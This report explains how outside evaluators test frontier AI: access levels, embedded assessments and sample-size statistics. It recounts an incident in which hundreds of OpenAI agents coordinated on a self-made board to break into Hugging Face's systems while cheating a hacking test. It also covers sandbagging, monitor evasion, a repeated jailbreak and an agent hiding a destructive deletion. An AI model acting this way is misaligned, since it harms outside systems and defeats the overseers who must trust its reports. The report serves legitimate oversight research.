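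In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing the models' hacking skills. Within days the agents had set up a new board. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for help elsewhere, and from 10 July they worked their way into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. OpenAI's security team received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

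The internal prototype drove most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part and, unlike the prototype, went through an outside test before its public release. METR published that evaluation on 26 June. But in July OpenAI was running Sol with reduced safeguards, and some Sol agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. An evaluation of whether a product is safe to release doesn't assess what the same model might do in an internal experiment.

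Checkpoint tests by an outsider might not have prevented the attack, because an agent working alone in an evaluator's test would have had no message board to find. An outsider reading the training records might have noticed the board, but would also have needed someone at the company with a duty to respond. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the board in May, yet the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about it or understand its importance. OpenAI's own monitoring might have worked sooner, but the company had not switched on its monitoring of the models' reasoning for these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

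The investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, first came to OpenAI's offices on 29 July. Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent root-cause investigations in which outsiders could search training data to see how often similar things had happened before.

### While only the company uses the model

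Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it to customers. At this stage, a third party can examine what the company's AI agents could do inside the company without anyone noticing. The findings can affect which systems the agents may use, how closely the company monitors them, and whether it keeps using them.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. This depended on whether the agents had the ability, whether they would try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the work.

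METR measured ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They did much worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or a sense of what an opponent might do.

The evidence on whether agents would try was mixed. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring had caught many harmful actions, though its quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort.

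METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

The Hugging Face attack came two months later and fits these conclusions fairly well. OpenAI's staff had started the test runs themselves, so it was arguably not a rogue deployment, but hundreds of agents worked together for days in ways that nobody had approved. Once the security team investigated, OpenAI began shutting down the runs. The attack also shows how quickly such a study becomes outdated. METR assessed the companies in February and March, before OpenAI began the training runs for the main model behind the attack in May or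 June.

METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for this kind of risk than one assessment per public release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. It also proposes that developers work with METR on evidence about their internal incidents, whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up their research.

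Outsiders can also review a company's argument at this stage. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some non-public material, and judged that it did not adequately support the conclusion. Such a review can find that a company has not shown its models to be safe, but further tests are needed to find out whether they are dangerous.

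### The weeks before release

Third-party testing is most established in the weeks before release. The model is nearly finished by then, so evaluators can test something close to what customers will get. The developer can still postpone the launch, limit who gets access or add safeguards, but retraining is much more expensive by this point, and the company may already have announced a release date.

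Most of OpenAI's independent evaluations take place before a model's release. For GPT-5, biology and cybersecurity evaluators tested the model both with and without its safeguards, which helped them distinguish what it could do from what it would do with safeguards in place. Such tests need more access than a customer gets, which is one reason the developer's cooperation matters so much at this stage.

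Expert probing can help show whether a novice could follow a model's advice, which a high score on exam-style virology questions does not. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to invent biological scenarios and work through them from start to finish with a helpful-only version of the model. The specialists rated how much it could help an expert like themselves compared with a novice, and noted where it gave useful help with a particular step and where it only summarised. Specialists can tell sound laboratory advice from plausible nonsense, but they have to imagine how a novice would use it. A study in which novices attempt a harmless version of the task would be stronger evidence, though few evaluators have time to run one before a launch.

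AISI deals with short deadlines by running quick automated tests first and going deeper only if the results are worrying or surprising. This saves weeks when a model is harmless, but a mistake in the quick tests could mean that AISI never runs the thorough ones. AISI has called the reliability of this approach an open scientific question.

Recent models make quick tests harder to interpret. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so a model may appear to have solved a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. In tests of behaviour, a model can seem safer than it is, because it may act more safely when it recognises a test, as Apollo Research (2026) warned. Evaluators can look for both problems by reading transcripts and repeating tests under different conditions, but this takes time, which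 is short just before a launch.

### After release

After release, outsiders can test a model without the developer's help. METR lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with developers. It did the other three, all from 2025, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement.

A released model also needs retesting. AISI recommends testing again after a significant update, or when a model gains a new tool such as web search. An update can change a model's behaviour considerably, as when one in April 2025 caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. Retesting can be worthwhile even if the developer has changed nothing, because other people may have found a better way to draw out the model's abilities or get round its safeguards.

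In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the tests it runs on each new model release. Its researchers write the benchmarks and publish every result, but they keep the questions private so that these do not end up in training data. The tracker started with 17 benchmarks, including tests of how well safeguards withstand requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

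Another benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that it has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that the testers run each variant five times. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

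Among the 20 models tested, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Rates vary so much between one company's models that customers cannot judge a model by its developer. Customers can use the results to choose a model or decide how closely to supervise it. Developers can use them to improve the next version, or to update the current one if it runs on their own servers.

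Astra's low rate is weak evidence about the models OpenAI uses internally. The Hugging Face attack was an extreme case of cheating on a test. OpenAI later found that a model could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same exercises when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. Outsiders who test only released products cannot learn how an unreleased model behaves when OpenAI tests it internally without those protections.

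## What access do evaluators need for a sound result?

Starting early is of limited use to evaluators who can only chat with the model. They also need information about how the developer built and tested it, enough time, and enough computing power to run the tests properly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats model access, information and time separately, because a company can provide plenty of one and little of another. The paper's scheme leaves out computing power, which can change a result just as much.

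### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its answers. The evaluator may also get much more than a customer does, including earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, a way to switch off the safety filters, and the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as it reasons towards an answer. These extras help distinguish a model that cannot answer a question from one that refuses to. But an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. They will probably miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, unless they happen to type that trigger.

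Grey-box access reveals some of the model's inner workings. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every token it could write next. Suppose a model would pick a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question once in 2,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only the answers could ask 1,000 times and would probably never see that answer, while one who sees the probabilities could read the 0.05% probability after asking once. This works less well if the model reasons at length first, because each line of reasoning can lead to different probabilities.

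Grey-box access can also let evaluators see how the safety filters respond to a prompt. It can let them fine-tune the model too, by training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that refusal training had hidden, so it gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could achieve.

White-box access lets evaluators see and change what happens inside the model. They can read its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and its gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output. For example, they could train a simple detector for activations that tend to accompany lying, then use it when the model denies being able to do something. They could also alter the activations to see whether a hidden ability appears.

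According to Charnock and colleagues, such methods can uncover dangerous capabilities that prompting misses. However, the evidence comes from models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried full white-box access on a closed model.

### Information and time

Some of the most useful evidence is in the developer's files. Evaluators can examine the training data to see what a model may have learned, and the details of its tools to see what it will be able to do in practice. The developer's own test results and the design of its safeguards show evaluators where to look for weaknesses.

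A developer can share each of these in more or less detail. When METR evaluated one of OpenAI's models in 2025, OpenAI confirmed that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This was reassuring, but METR would have needed the full reports and transcripts to judge whether OpenAI's tests were any good. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, partly because details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore plans to give evaluators deep access to this information and have them publish evidence and conclusions.

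Documents can change an evaluator's mind even without new tests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. Examples left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited.

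Evaluators also need time to use what they receive. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With less than three weeks, evaluators usually have to rely on tests they already have, and may not be able to repeat one that went wrong. But longer evaluations require more supervision by the developer's staff, and the model may change so much in the meantime that evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets.

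Giving evaluators more of one kind of access can only partly make up for restricting another. An evaluator with little time benefits from access to token probabilities, because precise results then take fewer samples, but would gain little from another thousand pages of documents. An evaluator with months to read the documents could still miss a backdoor that only white-box methods would reveal.

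### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and control over filters | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, and direct access to the filters |
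| Information | Outline of the training data, the model's standing instructions, its safeguards and how well they work, and statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods and non-public tool settings | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and the filters' thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
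| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Many evaluators don't get even AL1. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but had only three days, far short of 20. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within developers' reach, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with those that remain. Companies have also provided parts of it before. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have told AISI and CAISI how their filters work and where they are weak.

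The levels could make evaluations easier to compare, but only if people use them in the same way. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, uses the same three labels. But it places the raw chain of thought and the model's standing instructions in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues place both in AL1. An evaluation report should therefore name the level and list what the evaluators could see and do.

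### Access is not the same as assurance

In the same month, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which are easy to confuse with AL1 to AL3. The AALs describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe what a developer gave the evaluators.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and look at the whole company as well as its models. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

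Evaluators who get AL3 access to a model for six weeks may learn a great deal about it. But they can offer little assurance about the developer's overall safety if they cannot confirm that the developer uses the same version and never examine how it supervises its AI agents. An auditor who reads incident logs and interviews staff might learn more about the developer's overall safety, even without access to the model's activations.

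METR's experience suggests that deeper access helps. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers provided more direct access to non-public information than in earlier outside evaluations. METR (2026) reports that the depth of access and breadth of analysis let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed.

But access does not always give evaluators a clear answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take more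 of the reasoning on trust than METR did.

### How a weak test produces a low score

Even with good access, an evaluator won't get a sound result without drawing out what the model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains how much this depends on the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software that lets a model carry out a task. For instance, long tasks can produce more text than a model can keep track of. A harness can deal with this through compaction, which preserves the important information as the work goes on. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises with compaction, so an evaluator who left it out would have underestimated the model.

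The computing budget can have a similar effect. When AISI raised the limit in its hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the highest budget. The score at 10 million tokens was accurate for that budget but understated what the model could do. A developer who used it to decide that the model needed no further safeguards would have made a dangerous mistake. OpenAI recommends that evaluators who see scores still rising describe their result as a lower bound.

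The right harness depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. To compare two models, it makes sense to give both the same tools and budget, even if neither does its best. To estimate what a model can do for a capable user, evaluators should use the best set-up that such a user could reasonably assemble. To test safeguards, they should use a set-up like the attacker's. AISI's experts, for example, used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied one jailbreak to GPT-5.5 repeatedly. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied, including in long conversations where the model used tools. A tester who typed in a few prompts by hand might have concluded that the safeguards were strong.

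OpenAI advises evaluators on how to draw out its models' abilities and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex. This is sensible, since many users have it. But an attacker can build a better tool, so evaluators need enough access to build one too.

Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take people about 13 hours. After reviewers threw out the successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator who received only the final scores could not have made this correction.

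### No successes in 300 attempts

Even with a good harness, a run of failures can be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a model makes 300 independent attempts to break into a simulated company network, and all of them fail. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

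A quick way to get nearly the same answer is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying. Over 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^500 ≈ 0.993, or more than 99%

The test therefore has not ruled out that a persistent attacker using the model would almost certainly succeed. At a 1% success rate, the attacker would need 100 attempts per success on average. If each attempt cost $20, a successful break-in would cost about $2,000, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Where evaluators can measure this expected cost, OpenAI recommends reporting it alongside the success rate.

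The true rate could be far below 1%, or zero, but showing this takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 500 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, an evaluator would need to see about 29,000 attempts without a success.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker's set-up is no better than the evaluator's. If the harness lacks a tool the task needs, every attempt may fail for the same reason, and 29,000 failures would reveal little about an attacker who has the tool. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. This is easy in a network break-in, because the attacker can tell whether they got in. Someone with 500 plausible laboratory protocols, only one of which works, would still have to find out which one. Repeated attempts are therefore a more immediate worry for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

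### Who pays for the computing?

Larger budgets, repeated attempts and reviews of long transcripts all cost money. The six days that Wijk and colleagues spent at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack took about $400,000 worth of AI model use, according to METR's October 2026 proposal for assessing loss-of-control risks.

Few non-profits could pay this much for every investigation. A developer can provide the computing for free, but it then decides how many attempts the evaluator can make. Even a company that grants excellent model access could get a reassuring result, perhaps unintentionally, by providing too little computing. Evaluation reports should therefore state how much computing the evaluators had and whether they ran out.

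### When a model recognises the test

More attempts don't help if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. A model may sandbag, or deliberately do badly, for example because a high score could lead its developer to restrict it.

According to OpenAI, Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging in a situation where the model understood that high scores might stop its release or lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of these runs, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison runs. So GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have behaved well because it realised what Apollo was testing. An evaluator can't tell which from the scores alone.

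Apollo could report the problem only because OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning. A customer would have seen only a series of correct answers. Access to the reasoning is fairly easy to grant, and METR and Apollo have had it in their evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5.

Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough, because the model could recognise a test without writing this down. White-box access might help, since evaluators could look for signs of recognition in the activations, or try to suppress those signs and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But a detector trained on obvious tests might miss subtler ones, and suppressing some activations could disrupt the model in other ways.

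Evaluators can also study what the model did when nobody was testing it. The developer has records of its agents' everyday work, including mistakes and attempts to get round restrictions. These records are hard to interpret because nobody controlled the conditions, but the model had less reason to think it was in a test. Outsiders cannot produce this evidence themselves, however good their harness is.

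### What could leak

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting access. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out hidden details of a model's design. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model learns how to make it more dangerous, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan an attack. Evaluators who work with several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how between them.

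Hurel and colleagues built their Access–Risk Matrix to help developers think through such dangers. It sets six types of access, ranging from sending prompts to using the computing infrastructure, against seven categories of risk:

- someone steals a working copy of the model
- someone learns enough about how the developer built it to make a similar one
- someone tampers with the model
- someone gets round its safeguards
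- someone exposes sensitive information by accident
- an attacker steals an evaluator's login details
- an evaluator's access stays open after the work has ended.

The matrix gives a rough severity rating for each access-related risk. Rating the risks separately is useful because they call for different precautions. An evaluator who can only send prompts could still collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, so the developer might limit and monitor the number of queries. An evaluator who can change the weights could plant a backdoor, so the developer should provide a separate copy of the model and never release that copy.

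It is unclear how likely these threats are. In the most relevant case that Hurel and colleagues describe, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Most of their other examples don't involve evaluators, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the RUSI project, but the report argues against blanket restrictions on access.

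### Protecting both sides' secrets

The LLaMA researchers received the model itself. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators work through a controlled interface. This works even for some white-box methods, since an evaluator can request activations or a round of fine-tuning without downloading the model. The developer can also give each evaluator only the access the task requires, close accounts automatically on an agreed date, and log what people do. It can keep the most sensitive documents in a room at its offices.

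Evaluators can take their own precautions against leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes it harder for one developer's secrets to reach another through a casual conversation.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, above all their test questions, which must stay out of the training data. But when an evaluator runs a test on the developer's servers, the developer can usually see the questions.

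One possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer where a program can run without anyone looking inside. The developer would put in the model, the evaluator would put in the questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Another possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving that something is true without revealing the underlying information. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular score while keeping the weights secret, but this would not prove that the test was good.

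According to Charnock and colleagues, such tools still need to become more efficient for very large computations and easier to operate. Some enclaves, for example, require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise documents too sensitive for auditors to read. The auditors would have to trust the summary, which might leave out something important. They could avoid this by sending a few people under strict non-disclosure agreements to read the originals at the developer's offices.

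## What happens when evaluators work inside the company?

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside an AI developer for weeks or months, with access to its internal systems, records and staff. They may use its computers, question its engineers and study how its AI agents behave in everyday work. They still work for their own organisation and can publish some of what they find. In a smaller version, a few people visit the developer's offices to read secret documents.

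METR made the first attempt at working inside a company in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its system for monitoring AI agents. The second was the six-day investigation at OpenAI of the Hugging Face attack. In September the heads of both companies promised to let evaluators work inside them on a larger scale, and the first agreements followed that autumn.

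### The case for a desk in the building

Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and meat inspectors already work on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier AI needs something similar. The paper comes mainly from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, and Charnock is also the first author of the AL1 to AL3 access-level scheme.

Proponents of working inside the company mainly argue that many risks depend on how a developer uses its models internally. Someone who tests a checkpoint remotely can't see which tasks the company gives its agents, what the agents are allowed to access, or who monitors them. The developer could build a copy of its systems for outsiders, but the real systems change constantly, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that the copy was accurate. METR's pilot at Anthropic supports this argument. It uncovered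 several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that METR described as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Working on site can also be safer than remote access. Remote evaluators need login details to reach the developer's models over the internet, and an attacker could steal those login details. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier that year. The key was for public models, but a stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more serious. On site, evaluators can use the company's own computers in a locked room, much as European Central Bank inspectors do when they visit a bank.

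Evaluators on site can follow up more easily when something puzzles them. At OpenAI, the team from METR and Redwood Research asked how the company had put together the data they were reading, and requested a fuller set of transcripts. Even on site, however, they could not query the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data. They also had too little time to analyze all the material themselves, so they left much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

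Evaluators who already work inside a company can start investigating sooner when something goes wrong. The outside investigators arrived nine days after OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to shorten such delays, because the contracts and working arrangements may already exist and the evaluators may already know the systems.

### What the developer risks

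An evaluator working inside the company might overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, which could help a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work, logging what they do, and making them wait before they can join a rival. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States, for example, must wait one year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. With a strong enough waiting rule, an evaluator could be less of a risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to join a competitor straight away.

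An assessment could also create evidence for a lawsuit. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the US bank to produce a consultant's report on the breach. A court could also order an AI developer to produce an evaluator's report, while a rival that had kept evaluators out would have no such report to produce. As long as assessments are voluntary, the more open company therefore takes the greater legal risk. Charnock and colleagues think developers will mostly have to accept this risk, since evaluators can't provide real assurance without some chance of finding something embarrassing.

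They also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the evaluators publish. This seems unwise. A company that expected a bad report could simply leave, so the published reports would be misleadingly reassuring. At the least, the evaluators would need the right to announce that the company had withdrawn.

An evaluator who spends four months at one company also has less time to test other companies' models, and few organisations can do this work.

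### Seven questions to settle in advance

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that developers and evaluators should settle before an assessment begins. The table gives the main options and the paper's recommendations.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, the models' alignment | At least all three, and later a wider range |
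| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long does it last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after an event, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
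| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, evaluator independence, legal protections | Agree on all of them beforehand |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with the evaluator in control of the text |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee responsible for the response, then the board, and eventually government if the company fails to act |

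One proposal would let evaluators see anything they asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with them. The alternative is to agree on a list of permitted material at the start and let the developer refuse any further request. A list is easier to manage, but it works badly when evaluators are looking for problems nobody has thought of, because they don't yet know what material they will need.

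Evaluators would examine three areas, all concerning the developer's own use of AI. For monitoring, they would check whether the company watches the agent activity that matters, recognises harmful behaviour and responds properly to warnings. For permissions and security controls, they would check what the agents are allowed to do and whether the agents can get round those limits. For alignment, they would look for deception and similar behaviour throughout a model's life, and ask whether the developer's training methods will still work on more capable models.

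The Hugging Face attack involved failures in all three areas, so an assessment of only one would have missed much of the problem.

### Testing the developer's claims

Apollo Research organises its assessments around the developer's safety claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify these claims and publish the results.

For scheming, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence in order to continue safely. They concern subversion, which means that a model tries to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control:

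1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. No model attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. The developer would detect a model's reasoning about subversion.

These claims call for different evidence. To test the first, evaluators could search the training records for tasks in which a model earned a reward by bypassing a control. For the second, they could run their own tests on several checkpoints. The third requires records of what the company's agents did in everyday work. For the fourth, evaluators could plant examples of subversive reasoning and see whether the company notices them.

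The third claim also depends heavily on the fourth. If a developer can't recognise subversive reasoning, a search of its records that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened. The third claim is also much easier to disprove than to prove. One clear attempt would refute it, but evaluators could read a million transcripts, find nothing, and still have missed an attempt somewhere else.

Separate claims make it harder for a company to offer vague reassurance. Evaluators can report that the second claim held up and that they could not test the third, instead of calling the model safe. However, evaluators who concentrate on the four claims could miss a danger that no claim covers. People could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether the cheating that led to the Hugging Face attack was subversion in Apollo's sense.

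### What the companies promised

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for limits on the pace of AI development, starting with embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to an ongoing arrangement. He considered embedded evaluators key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

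Nobody had agreed on what "employee-like" access meant, and ordinary employees can't see everything either. Charnock and colleagues sensibly propose giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers.

Within ten days of Altman's promise, OpenAI published the four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to work to. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these included time for the company to fix problems before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw an attacker could use. It is harder to justify for, say, a finding that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

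Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees workspace in its offices, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the access as employee-level. Anthropic's programme also includes SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

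A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares the main known terms of these four arrangements and of METR's arrangement at Anthropic. A dash marks an unclear term.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
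|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety reviews of internal AI systems | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether it would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment |
| Staff | Six | Six | – | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Interpretability researchers |
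| Duration | – | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Access | Internal tools, on company equipment | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Model internals |
| Payment | METR takes no funding from frontier developers | – | METR takes no funding from frontier developers | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | – |
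| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | – | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
| Publication | Evidence and conclusions | Two reports | – | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |
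| Escalation | – | – | – | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee | – |

### How close is this to an employee's access?

On paper, METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the September promises. But a good assessment takes more than access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reported.

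OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It will see internal information that outside evaluators have generally not had before, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

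METR has more freedom than Transluce to direct its assessment. Its first assessment covers a single training run, but within that run and the agreed limits, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. Transluce is reviewing tests that OpenAI wrote, although it can also run some of its own. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

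Goodfire's role is different again because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the company down. Goodfire's work could well prevent accidents, but people outside OpenAI should probably not treat it as an independent check on the company.

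OpenAI's defence is that embedded assessment is new and has no established standards. It told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, including those most important for assessing safety claims. Starting small is reasonable when neither side has done this before, but the explanation is weaker because Altman's promise in September was not limited to a small pilot.

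Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, welcomes the programme because OpenAI did it voluntarily and chose credible partners. But he notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord, without mentioning Altman's much stronger promise. He takes this as a sign that the company may be backing away from that promise, and hopes he is wrong.

### Whom may the evaluators question?

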